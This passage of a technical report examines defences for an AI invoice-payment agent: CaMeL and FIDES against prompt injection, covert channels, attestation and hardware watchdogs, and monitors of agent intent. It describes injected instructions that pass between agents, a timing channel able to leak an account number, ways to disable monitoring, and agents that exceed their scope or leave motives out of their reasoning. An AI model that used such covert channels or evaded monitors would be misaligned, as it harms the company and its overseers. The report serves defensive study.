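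Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policies in force, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that did no harm. The cost is visible in the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

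| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Policies cut the ordinary agent's average success rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 points of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points.

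Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill, and the policy forbids acting on a file in this way. The invoice agent has the same problem, so its company would need to define precisely which parts of an invoice may influence a payment. Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company has to decide which data to trust without knowing where an attack will come from.

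### Newer results with CaMeL

Tests in 2026 found weaknesses in CaMeL and showed how its cost changes with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In its example, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

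The first two agents correctly treat the text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then puts the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions and sends the email. The label marking the text as untrusted is lost between agents, even though every agent has followed CaMeL's design. The same could happen if the invoice agent pasted text from an invoice into a request to a sub-agent.

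Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and configuration. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
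| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL helped the older models resist attacks much better, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. For a company using a recent model, CaMeL's main advantage is therefore its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

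On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share for those two models by less than one further point. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before it saw any data and couldn't add steps that later proved necessary. This should matter less for invoices, which usually need the same few steps.

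Those figures come from running CaMeL without data policies, so they show only the effect of separating instructions from data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with the policies switched on.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks that CaMeL's labels miss. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable is never changed and so never receives a "secret" label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Another leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

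Their alternative is a small programming language that labels every value. A proof checked in Lean shows that untrusted or secret data can't influence results it shouldn't, although whether a program finishes can still leak some information. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Checking a whole plan in advance

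CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies when the call happens. Because CaMeL writes its plan as a program in advance, other software can also check the whole plan before the first step runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could occur. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets the path as feedback and can revise the plan.

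This makes it possible to check rules about what must happen later. For rule 5, the checker could reject any plan that opens a supplier's query and can end without a reply. The check doesn't guarantee that the reply will be sent, because the mail server could fail.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". *CaMeLoT* caught all seven plans that broke them, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap illustrates a difference in design but doesn't show how often it matters. *CaMeLoT* could also reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts available only during the run. Rule 2 does too when the agent hasn't yet read the invoice amounts, so the company would still need its payment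 gateway.

### Covert channels

Labels follow data only through the channels that a system's designers anticipated. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program can leak secrets through other channels. In Schroeder de Witt's retelling in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The owner is not allowed to see the data but receives a copy of the bill, so the program could hide information in the exact amount.

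Later researchers call such unintended routes covert channels. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists several that agents could use: the time between requests, the length of a message, the choice to make a request or not, and the choice between equally good phrasings. FIDES does not cover timing or the size of network messages, and it lets some information escape through the order of an agent's tool calls.

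Even a slow channel can carry a bank account number. If the invoice agent can send each reply in any of 16 quarter-hour slots, each choice of slot can encode four bits. An 18-digit account number contains about 60 bits, so 15 replies would be enough to send it.

The company could send all replies at fixed times, pad them to the same length or restrict them to templates. *AgenticOS* uses such measures and aims to make covert channels slow and easy to monitor, because it considers complete elimination impossible. Lampson likewise suggested reducing the capacity of any channel one can't remove.

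Schroeder de Witt argues that shrinking a channel does not always reduce harm. A capable agent working with an outsider could send only the most damaging fact, and a single bit may reveal whether a person is likely to default on a loan. The argument is theoretical and requires an agent that cooperates with the recipient. The invoice company is much more likely to be harmed by a forged invoice or a careless email. Covert channels matter more when an agent handles valuable secrets that fit in a few bits, such as whether a merger will go ahead.

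### Who writes the policies

When experts translate written rules into a formal policy by hand, a single error can give someone unintended access, as *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes.

Such errors are easy to make with Rule 2. If the policy didn't reject negative amounts, an order for −€10,000 could lower the day's total and allow more payments. If the gateway identified suppliers by the name in the order, "Adler" and "Adler Ltd" would each have their own €5,000 threshold. The original rule also doesn't define a day. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay a supplier €5,000 at 23:59 and another €5,000 two minutes later.

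Language models can do much of the rule writing, with mixed accuracy. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write *AgentSpec* rules. For household robots, 95.6% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71.0% of risky actions. They caught 87.3% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Current models would probably do better than o1, which was an early reasoning model.

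The translation method also affects how many rules are handled correctly. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 English statements into Rego for OPA. Their system identifies who may do what to which resource, then checks and tests the resulting code. It correctly handled 87.5% of the rules that deny access, compared with 37.5% for a single prompt. For rules that depend on who owns a file, the figures were 100% and 40%. These percentages could come from samples as small as eight and five rules, so they are rough. An error rate of one in eight "deny" rules would also be far too high for a payment system.

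Several systems don't let a language model write the policy directly. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, the model fills in a fixed template, and an ordinary program turns the template into a policy. *CaMeLoT* does something similar when it extracts rules from a user's request. This prevents malformed policies, but the model can still enter the wrong limit in a valid template.

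A solver can check a policy only against the requirements it is given. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses one to check whether a Cedar policy written by a model meets formal requirements, but the system also generates those requirements. If the same misunderstanding appears in both, the policy will pass. To test for this, *AutoCedar* compares its output with existing correct policies for 200 cases.

A company has no such reference policy, but it can write down examples and the decisions it expects. For rule 2, these might include three payments of €3,000 to one supplier, a payment of exactly €5,000, a negative amount, and two payments on either side of midnight. A finance officer can judge these cases without reading any code. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records its decisions, and comparing those decisions with real work before the policy blocks anything.

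These tests show that the policy is right, but not that the gateway is still using it. Anyone with administrator rights on the gateway's server could raise the limit to €200,000 or reset the day's total, and the gateway's own software might not show the change.

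## What does hardware add to software controls?

Hardware can protect the payment gateway even from its administrator, because controlling a machine's software does not give access to all of its hardware. A processor can prove which program it is running, a second processor can monitor the first, and an AI chip can limit how much computation it performs.

### How a machine proves what it is running

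A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. If the company runs its payment gateway in one, an administrator can still switch the gateway off but cannot read its keys or edit the day's total in its memory.

The bank can't tell from a payment order whether the gateway really runs in a TEE. Attestation provides a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software is running. The details differ between processors, but the main steps are:

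1. Measurement: before the gateway starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and settings and stores the hash where the gateway can't change it.
2. Challenge: the bank sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
3. Signing: the processor signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and the gateway's public key. The signing key depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
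4. Checking: the bank verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

If the checks succeed, the bank accepts payment orders signed with the gateway's key. An administrator who raises the limit to €200,000 changes the settings and therefore the hash, so the bank rejects the altered gateway.

The day's total needs separate protection. It changes with every payment, so it can't be part of the hash. The gateway also has to save it outside the TEE in case of a restart. Encryption stops the administrator from editing the saved file, but they could restart the gateway with a copy from early morning, when the total was still zero. To prevent this, the gateway could fetch the day's payments from the bank whenever it starts.

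### What attestation shows about rule 3

For rule 3, the payment gateway does the checking and the agent has to prove what it is. Attestation is more reliable than the operating system's report, which SPIRE normally uses, because an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify that report. If the agent's private key also never leaves the TEE, someone who copies the agent's files to another machine does not get the key.

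| What the gateway wants to know | Does attestation show it? |
|---|---|
| Is this the approved software package? | Yes, as it was when the program started |
| Does this key belong to that running copy? | Yes |
| Is the approved model producing the answers? | Only if the model also runs in an attested environment |
| Is the agent acting for the finance department? | No, the access token shows this |
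| Is the invoice genuine? | No |

If an attacker exploits a bug after the program has started, the hash stays the same. An attacker who sends a forged invoice doesn't need a bug, because the approved software reads the invoice as its designers intended.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists facts that an AI developer might use a TEE to prove to a regulator, such as that a particular safety test ran and gave a certain result, that training did not use a banned dataset, or that total computation stayed below a threshold. These facts all concern which program ran, on what data, or how much it computed. Whether the outcome is harmful usually depends on facts outside the machine, such as whether a supplier delivered the goods. A company could prove that it ran an approved fraud detector on an invoice and that the detector answered "genuine", but not that the answer was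 correct.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing means using TEEs to protect data while it is being processed. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three run on a server's main processor, but large language models run mostly on AI chips, so an invoice would leave the protected area as soon as the model read it.

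NVIDIA's H100 chip therefore has its own TEE. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts, and a TEE on the main processor verifies the chip's attestation report. If the company rents a server with this setup to run its own model, it can keep suppliers' bank details from the cloud provider's staff and check that the approved model is loaded.

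Cloud companies already use this kind of attestation to separate customers who share machines. For agents, it is available but little tested. Ansari judges that research is still needed to prove in detail what an AI workload did, to a standard that would satisfy a regulator. One reason he gives is that confidential computing covered only one AI chip at a time, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. His sources for this limit are older, and NVIDIA had said its next generation would add support for several chips, so this may now be less of an obstacle.

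The record of earlier TEEs is a reason for caution. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX with attacks such as Foreshadow, which exploited side effects of the processor's operation, and Plundervolt, which caused errors in its computations. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but if a cryptographic method built into the silicon becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip.

### A watchdog on the network connection

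A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the machine around it. NVIDIA Sentry is meant for the opposite case, in which an agent has escaped its sandbox and perhaps taken over the server. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a separate processor on the server's network connection. An agent that controls the server's kernel can disable Landlock and system-call filters, but the DPU runs its own software, separate from that kernel.

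*NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) compares this to web browsers, which made the internet safer by no longer trusting the code in web pages. The hardware version also benefits from its position. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the agent and the model run on separate sets of machines, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them. Every time the invoice agent needs to decide what to do next, the harness's request and the model's answer both pass through the DPU. Sentry can inspect them without relying on what the agent reports, and if it cuts the connection, the agent gets no further decisions from the model.

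However, a script that the agent has already started doesn't need the model and would keep running. To contain it, the DPU also has to block the server's other traffic. The design works only if no traffic can bypass the DPU. WWT, which sells NVIDIA equipment, notes that InfiniBand, a fast network used for training, runs through separate network cards instead of BlueField-4. A sub-agent on a server without a DPU would also be outside Sentry's control.

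NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, describes the component that handles the traffic, called DOCA Tower. It is built on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and intercepts traffic in both directions. The article's AI-generated summary adds several details. When the agent sends a request, Tower:

1. decrypts it;
2. evaluates it against rules written for Open Policy Agent;
3. takes into account which software sent it, based on the hashes of the container and its programs;
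4. can pass it to specialised AI models that classify the agent's behaviour.

The classifiers can work inline, holding each request until they have checked it, or out of band, checking a copy while the request continues. An inline classifier delays every payment order but can stop a bad one, while an out-of-band classifier may flag a bad order after the money has left. Faster chips make inline checks more practical. In December, NVIDIA said that companies including CrowdStrike and Cisco had run their agent security models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems.

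### Reading the server's memory from outside

Another component, DOCA Argus, identifies which program on the server sent a request, since traffic alone doesn't show this. It reads the server's memory directly from the DPU, without installing anything on the server.

According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the Linux kernel version and uses a matching map to find the kernel's records in memory. From these it reconstructs which programs are running, their hashes, the files they have open and their network connections. An operator can give it a list of approved hashes. If the invoice agent replaced the payment tool with its own script, Argus could report a program that is not on the list. It also raises a high-severity alert if someone clears the history of commands typed into bash, a common Linux shell.

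The guide lists several limits. Argus monitors only Linux systems and recognises shell commands only in bash, and NVIDIA has tested it with only one family of virtual-machine software. It scans memory at intervals, so a program that starts and finishes between two scans might escape notice. By default, it does not send its reports to other systems.

An attacker who controls the server's kernel can alter the records that Argus reads. In that case, NVIDIA goes too far in calling the server's memory "the authoritative source of truth" about what the server is doing. Argus also needs a setting in the server's start-up configuration that lets the DPU read the server's memory. An administrator could presumably stop the monitoring by changing the setting and restarting the server, although the sudden lack of data would be suspicious.

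Argus itself only reports. Two other components can block actions:

- DOCA Vault checks every request to open, read or write a file on network storage. These requests pass through the DPU because a companion component, DOCA SNAP, makes the storage look like a local drive to the server. Vault could let the invoice tool read the invoice folder and refuse the same request from an unknown script. It relies on Argus to identify the program.
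- DOCA Flow works as a firewall that can block connections by address, even when their contents are encrypted.

For rule 1, these add a second enforcement point below the sandbox, so a kernel bug that defeats Landlock would not by itself give the agent access to the personnel folder.

TEEs conflict with memory inspection because a TEE keeps the rest of the machine, including Argus, from reading a program's memory. A company that runs its agent in a TEE therefore loses much of the information Argus could collect about that agent. Running the payment gateway in a TEE and leaving the agent open to inspection would avoid the conflict.

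### Company claims and what is shipping

The limits of Argus come from technical documentation, which customers can check against the product. The performance figures are NVIDIA's claims for its own hardware, and each covers less than it may seem to:

| NVIDIA's claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Sentry isolates an agent within milliseconds | How long it takes to notice that something is wrong |
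| Threat detection is up to 1,000 times faster | How it compares with security software installed on the server, since the comparison is with methods that install nothing |
| The DPU enforces policies at up to 800 gigabits per second | How fast AI classifiers can judge decrypted messages, since the figure is for network and file rules |
| Servers can run up to 20% more agents | How much a typical customer gains |

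The first claim matters most for safety. NVIDIA's (2026) overview of the reference architecture refers to quarantine within milliseconds once Sentry has detected a violation. If a hijacked agent sends an ordinary-looking payment to a criminal and nobody notices for two days, quick isolation will not recover the money. It would help much more against an agent that is copying thousands of files, because the sooner the agent is isolated, the fewer files it can copy.

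NVIDIA announced on 21 October that the reference architecture, a design for others to build from, was available, according to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026). Hardware makers and cloud providers were still preparing the infrastructure, security companies were adding support, and banks including BBVA and Santander were exploring the architecture.

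The parts are at different stages of release. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* lists Argus as software that customers can install, and it also runs on the older BlueField-3. NVIDIA planned early availability of BlueField-4 for 2026, as part of its Vera Rubin systems. *NVIDIA Adds 1,000x Faster DOCA Security to BlueField-4 STX*, an item from an investors' news service, reported in mid-2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production and that partners' storage systems with BlueField-4 would follow in the second half of the year. The adopters that NVIDIA listed in December use OpenShell, which also runs on ordinary servers, so the list does not show how many companies run Sentry.

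Sentry therefore gets the grade "available but little tested". The idea is sound because a check on a separate processor keeps working even if the server is compromised. But a company should test the isolation on its own machines before relying on it, just as it should try to break its own sandbox.

### The cost of reading encrypted traffic

Nearly all traffic between an agent and its services is encrypted, which limits what any proxy can check. Wei writes in *vArmor v0.10.1* that an earlier version of vArmor, another proxy for agents, could read the name of the site an agent was contacting but not the path, headers or response. For the invoice agent, such a proxy could confirm that a message was going to the payment gateway but could not check whether it ordered a payment of €32 or €32,000.

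To read more, the proxy has to decrypt each message, as OpenShell's supervisor does. Decryption takes processing time, but a DPU can do this work instead of the server's main processor. If the supervisor has already decrypted the same request, the proxy may repeat the work. Some programs accept only the certificate they expect, so the proxy can't read their traffic.

Confidentiality is a larger concern, because a proxy that decrypts traffic to the model holds every invoice and bank account number in readable form. This doesn't break rule 4 as long as the company runs the proxy, but the proxy's memory and logs become a valuable target. Decrypting the traffic also conflicts with confidential computing, where the company may want a connection that only the model's TEE can decrypt. The simplest compromise is to decrypt traffic only where the content matters, such as payment orders and outgoing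 email, and to apply address rules to everything else.

### Limits built into AI chips

Some proposals would build limits into the AI chips themselves. Most come from people who want governments to be able to regulate the training of powerful models or verify a treaty about it, and who have paid little attention to agents. Ansari collected 20 hardware-level mechanisms from this literature and rated each by how close it is to use:

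| Ansari's grade | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | 8 | Cloud billing records, export controls, physical inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by signal delay |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | 8 | Metering on the chip, flexHEGs, off-switches |
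| Speculative | No clear way to build it | 3 | Training that starts only if several parties sign |

The entries add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear in two grades. For example, reporting large training runs to a regulator is possible today, but a chip that refuses to work without a licence requires research. The eight entries in the top grade use existing records, inspections and legal powers, and none needs a new feature in the chip.

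Compute metering means counting the calculations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

A stronger design, by the researcher James Petrie, combines metering with a licence. A chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block starts with an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence containing that number. The block verifies the signature with a key built permanently into the chip. If the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuitry and the chip no longer works properly. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would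 use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the checks in a single additional processor. This "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the chip. It could count computation, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about what the chip has and has not done. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a flaw in the guarantee processor could defeat the whole scheme. The processor might also slow the chip down, and published work has not yet established by how much.

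Petrie and colleagues, who proposed flexHEGs, are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. According to Ansari, by April 2026 nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks. FlexHEGs therefore rank below the grade "prototype".

### Why a chip cannot judge a payment

Even if the invoice agent's model ran on a chip that metered computation perfectly, a single payment would not reach any threshold meant for training. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), so processing a 5,000-token invoice takes about 10¹⁵ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, which is ten billion times as many.

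A lower threshold would not help, because the chip multiplies large tables of numbers for both genuine and forged invoices, and invoices of the same length take nearly the same amount of computation. The invoices differ in whether the supplier sent them, and the chip has no information about that. A licence could limit the agent to 1,000 invoices a day, but it could not single out the forged ones among them.

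A flexHEG could do somewhat more, since it monitors data as well as quantities. For instance, it might ensure that the chip runs only an approved model, which would support rule 3. To enforce rule 2, it would need to recognise a payment order in the model's output, track the day's total payments across every chip the company uses, and check whether a person had approved the payment. These checks are much more convenient to make at the payment gateway.

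Ansari also points out that the literature has hardly any mechanisms for controlling models after training, when agents do their work. Chip-level limits may still help control who can train or run very large models, but they add little for the invoice agent.

### When the owner is the attacker

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of several secure processors. This is a modest worry for the invoice company, because its servers are in a locked room and neither a hijacked agent nor a criminal who sends forged invoices can attach probes to a circuit board.

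An owner who doesn't want the controls is in a much stronger position, with unlimited time and perhaps spare chips to practise on. Providers of confidential computing generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If an owner extracts the signing key from one chip, they can sign false statements that approved software is running, until the manufacturer revokes the key.

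Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting mostly look for weak firmware and flaws in the licence check, which current techniques can largely address. Well-funded groups can measure a chip's power use to infer its secrets, or disturb its voltage so that it accepts an invalid licence. States can take chips apart and edit their circuits. Editing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, so the greater danger is a backdoor inserted into every chip during design or manufacture.

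He concludes that hardware controls need not be unbreakable, as long as they make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two groups and leave evidence that inspectors can find when a state cheats. This is a reasonable goal for a treaty with inspections, but such controls offer less protection against an owner whom nobody inspects.

The owner can often avoid hardware controls without breaking them, by running the agent on a server without a DPU or leaving attestation switched off. Attestation limits the owner only if someone else requires it, as when a bank refuses payment orders from any gateway that can't prove what software it is running.

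### Replacement cycles and suppliers

A company can update OpenShell in an afternoon, but it has to install new hardware to get new hardware features. For instance, Argus supports BlueField-3, but NVIDIA describes Sentry as running on BlueField-4, so many existing servers would need new parts to run Sentry.

Limits inside AI chips would take much longer to introduce. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or about five and a half to eight years in total. In the meantime, older chips would keep working without the limits. Advanced chip production currently depends on a few manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes it possible to require a feature in nearly all new chips. Ansari expects this to become harder between about 2032 and 2036 as other countries build their own factories, so the limits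 might arrive too late even if work on them starts promptly.

Relying on one supplier is a drawback for the customer. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, NVIDIA supplies the AI chips, the main processors, the DPU, the sandbox and the watchdog. Sentry is independent of the server's software but still depends on NVIDIA, and a flaw in code that several layers share could weaken them all at once. Attestation similarly requires a verifier to trust the manufacturer whose key signed the statement.

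The company can reduce this risk by writing its rules for Open Policy Agent, which other products can also run, and by keeping the payment gateway on a separate machine with another manufacturer's TEE. For a single invoice agent, that separate gateway is probably the best use of hardware, while a DPU makes more sense in a data centre with hundreds of agents. Neither the gateway nor the DPU would enforce rule 6. Of the components described here, only Sentry's classifiers are designed to assess an agent's behaviour, and their value depends on how often they are right.

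## Can a monitor tell what an agent intends?

Rule 6 forbids the invoice agent from paying an invoice it has reason to believe is false. To enforce this rule, a monitor would have to estimate what the agent has concluded. Current monitors often recognise plainly dangerous actions, such as deleting a database the user never mentioned. They do worse when an action is wrong only because of a limit nobody stated or a fact the monitor cannot access. Because harmful actions are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms.

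### Three meanings of intent

"Intent" can mean the principal's purpose, which here is to pay suppliers what the company owes them. It can also mean the agent's stated plan, such as "The invoice matches the order, so I will pay it." A third meaning is the goal that best explains the agent's behaviour, regardless of what the agent writes.

All three can vary while the payment order stays the same. Suppose the agent orders a payment of €3,200 in four situations:

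| Situation | Stated plan | Goal that best explains the payment | Serves the company's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is genuine | Pay a valid invoice | Pay what the company owes | Yes |
| A forged invoice fools the agent | Pay a valid invoice | Pay what the company owes | No |
| The agent doubts a forged invoice but pays it | Pay a valid invoice | Get through the list of invoices | No |
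| Text in a forged invoice redirects the agent | Follow new instructions from finance | Do what the attacker wrote | No |

The same agent can send the gateway the same tool call, with the same valid token, for different purposes, so permission checks can't tell those purposes apart. As Reyzelman wrote in *Intent, Not Identity* (2026), an identity layer shows a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

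Only the third situation clearly breaks rule 6. In the second, the agent has no bad intention for a monitor to find, and the company needs better evidence about the invoice. But if the agent overlooked signs of forgery, it did have reason to believe the invoice was false, and the monitor has to judge the invoice as well as the agent.

Other work also often describes harm without hostile intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has injected instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes too far, for example by using a password it happened to find. A monitor that looked only for malice would miss both overeagerness and honest mistakes.

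### What a monitor can read

| Evidence | How a monitor turns it into a score | What it misses | Readiness grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | A model compares the tool calls with the principal's request | Facts that don't appear in the calls | In wide use for coding agents, little tested for payments |
| Written reasoning | A second model reads the agent's reasoning and rates how suspicious it is | Motives that the agent doesn't write down | Available but little tested |
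| Internal activations | A small classifier, called a probe, weighs numbers from inside the model | Behaviour unlike the probe's training examples | Prototype |

The company then chooses a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the action, and this choice sets the balance between misses and false alarms.

### Judging actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the next action. It doesn't read the agent's messages, because the agent might persuade it to approve something. It doesn't read tool results either, because injected instructions usually appear there.

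In Anthropic's tests, the first version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager. The last figure is rough because it represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

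Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study, while the 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

An independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found far higher miss rates. Three coding agents did maintenance jobs such as deleting old files, and their permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the benchmark allowed. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files as well, and its checker approved the action.

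The user in that example never mentioned that colleagues' files were off limits. The same was true of 132 of the 143 forbidden actions: they broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, both kinds of error fell sharply:

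| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

This explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Many of Anthropic's test cases were obviously dangerous, while Yang and colleagues' cases depended on a purpose the principal had not stated. The agents also behaved better once they had the limits, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 repeated tasks. The added limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company's instructions would probably be less complete. Still, before it buys a better monitor, the company should tell both the agent and the monitor which invoices count as payable.

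*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors can use evidence about permission to judge an operation. The same operation, such as a refund, was presented with evidence that made it either lawful or forbidden. For instance, a manager might have delegated the authority to issue refunds and later withdrawn it. Two of the eight monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because an operation such as a refund is not harmful in itself.

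Those results are encouraging for rule 6, but the monitors received all the relevant evidence and could trust it. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see tool results, so it would never see an invoice that reaches the agent as one. A monitor for rule 6 has to read the invoice, so a forger could deceive the monitor too.

### Catching a run before the damage

A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, generated 9,429 runs of coding agents based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and marked the step at which each harmful run went wrong. They then tested four monitors on 216 runs, half of them harmful, that they had kept separate:

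| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of catches within three steps after the run went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 types of fixed constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| A language model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns, then the model if unclear | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The text patterns seem to catch most harmful runs, but their alarms usually came in response to harmless code, before anything had gone wrong, and their timing was no better than chance. The language model did much better, although it was slower to recognise data theft and attempts to gain extra permissions. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that these runs, which models wrote, are tidier than real logs, so the rates may be higher than they would be on real logs.

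Waiting three steps would be too late for the invoice agent, because a payment takes only one step. The monitor has to score each payment order while the gateway holds it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads this text. If the invoice agent wrote "The bank details look wrong, but I was asked to clear the list today", the monitor would have direct evidence that the agent was about to break rule 6, which the tool call alone would not show.

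Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only if that reasoning is understandable and reasonably complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult problems, so a monitor would have had something useful to read. The ratings don't measure how often a monitor would catch a harmful action, and Emmons and colleagues caution that the ratings can't replace tests with models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

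An agent may also leave its real motive out of its written reasoning. Signs of bad intent in that reasoning are therefore useful evidence against the agent, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent means no harm.

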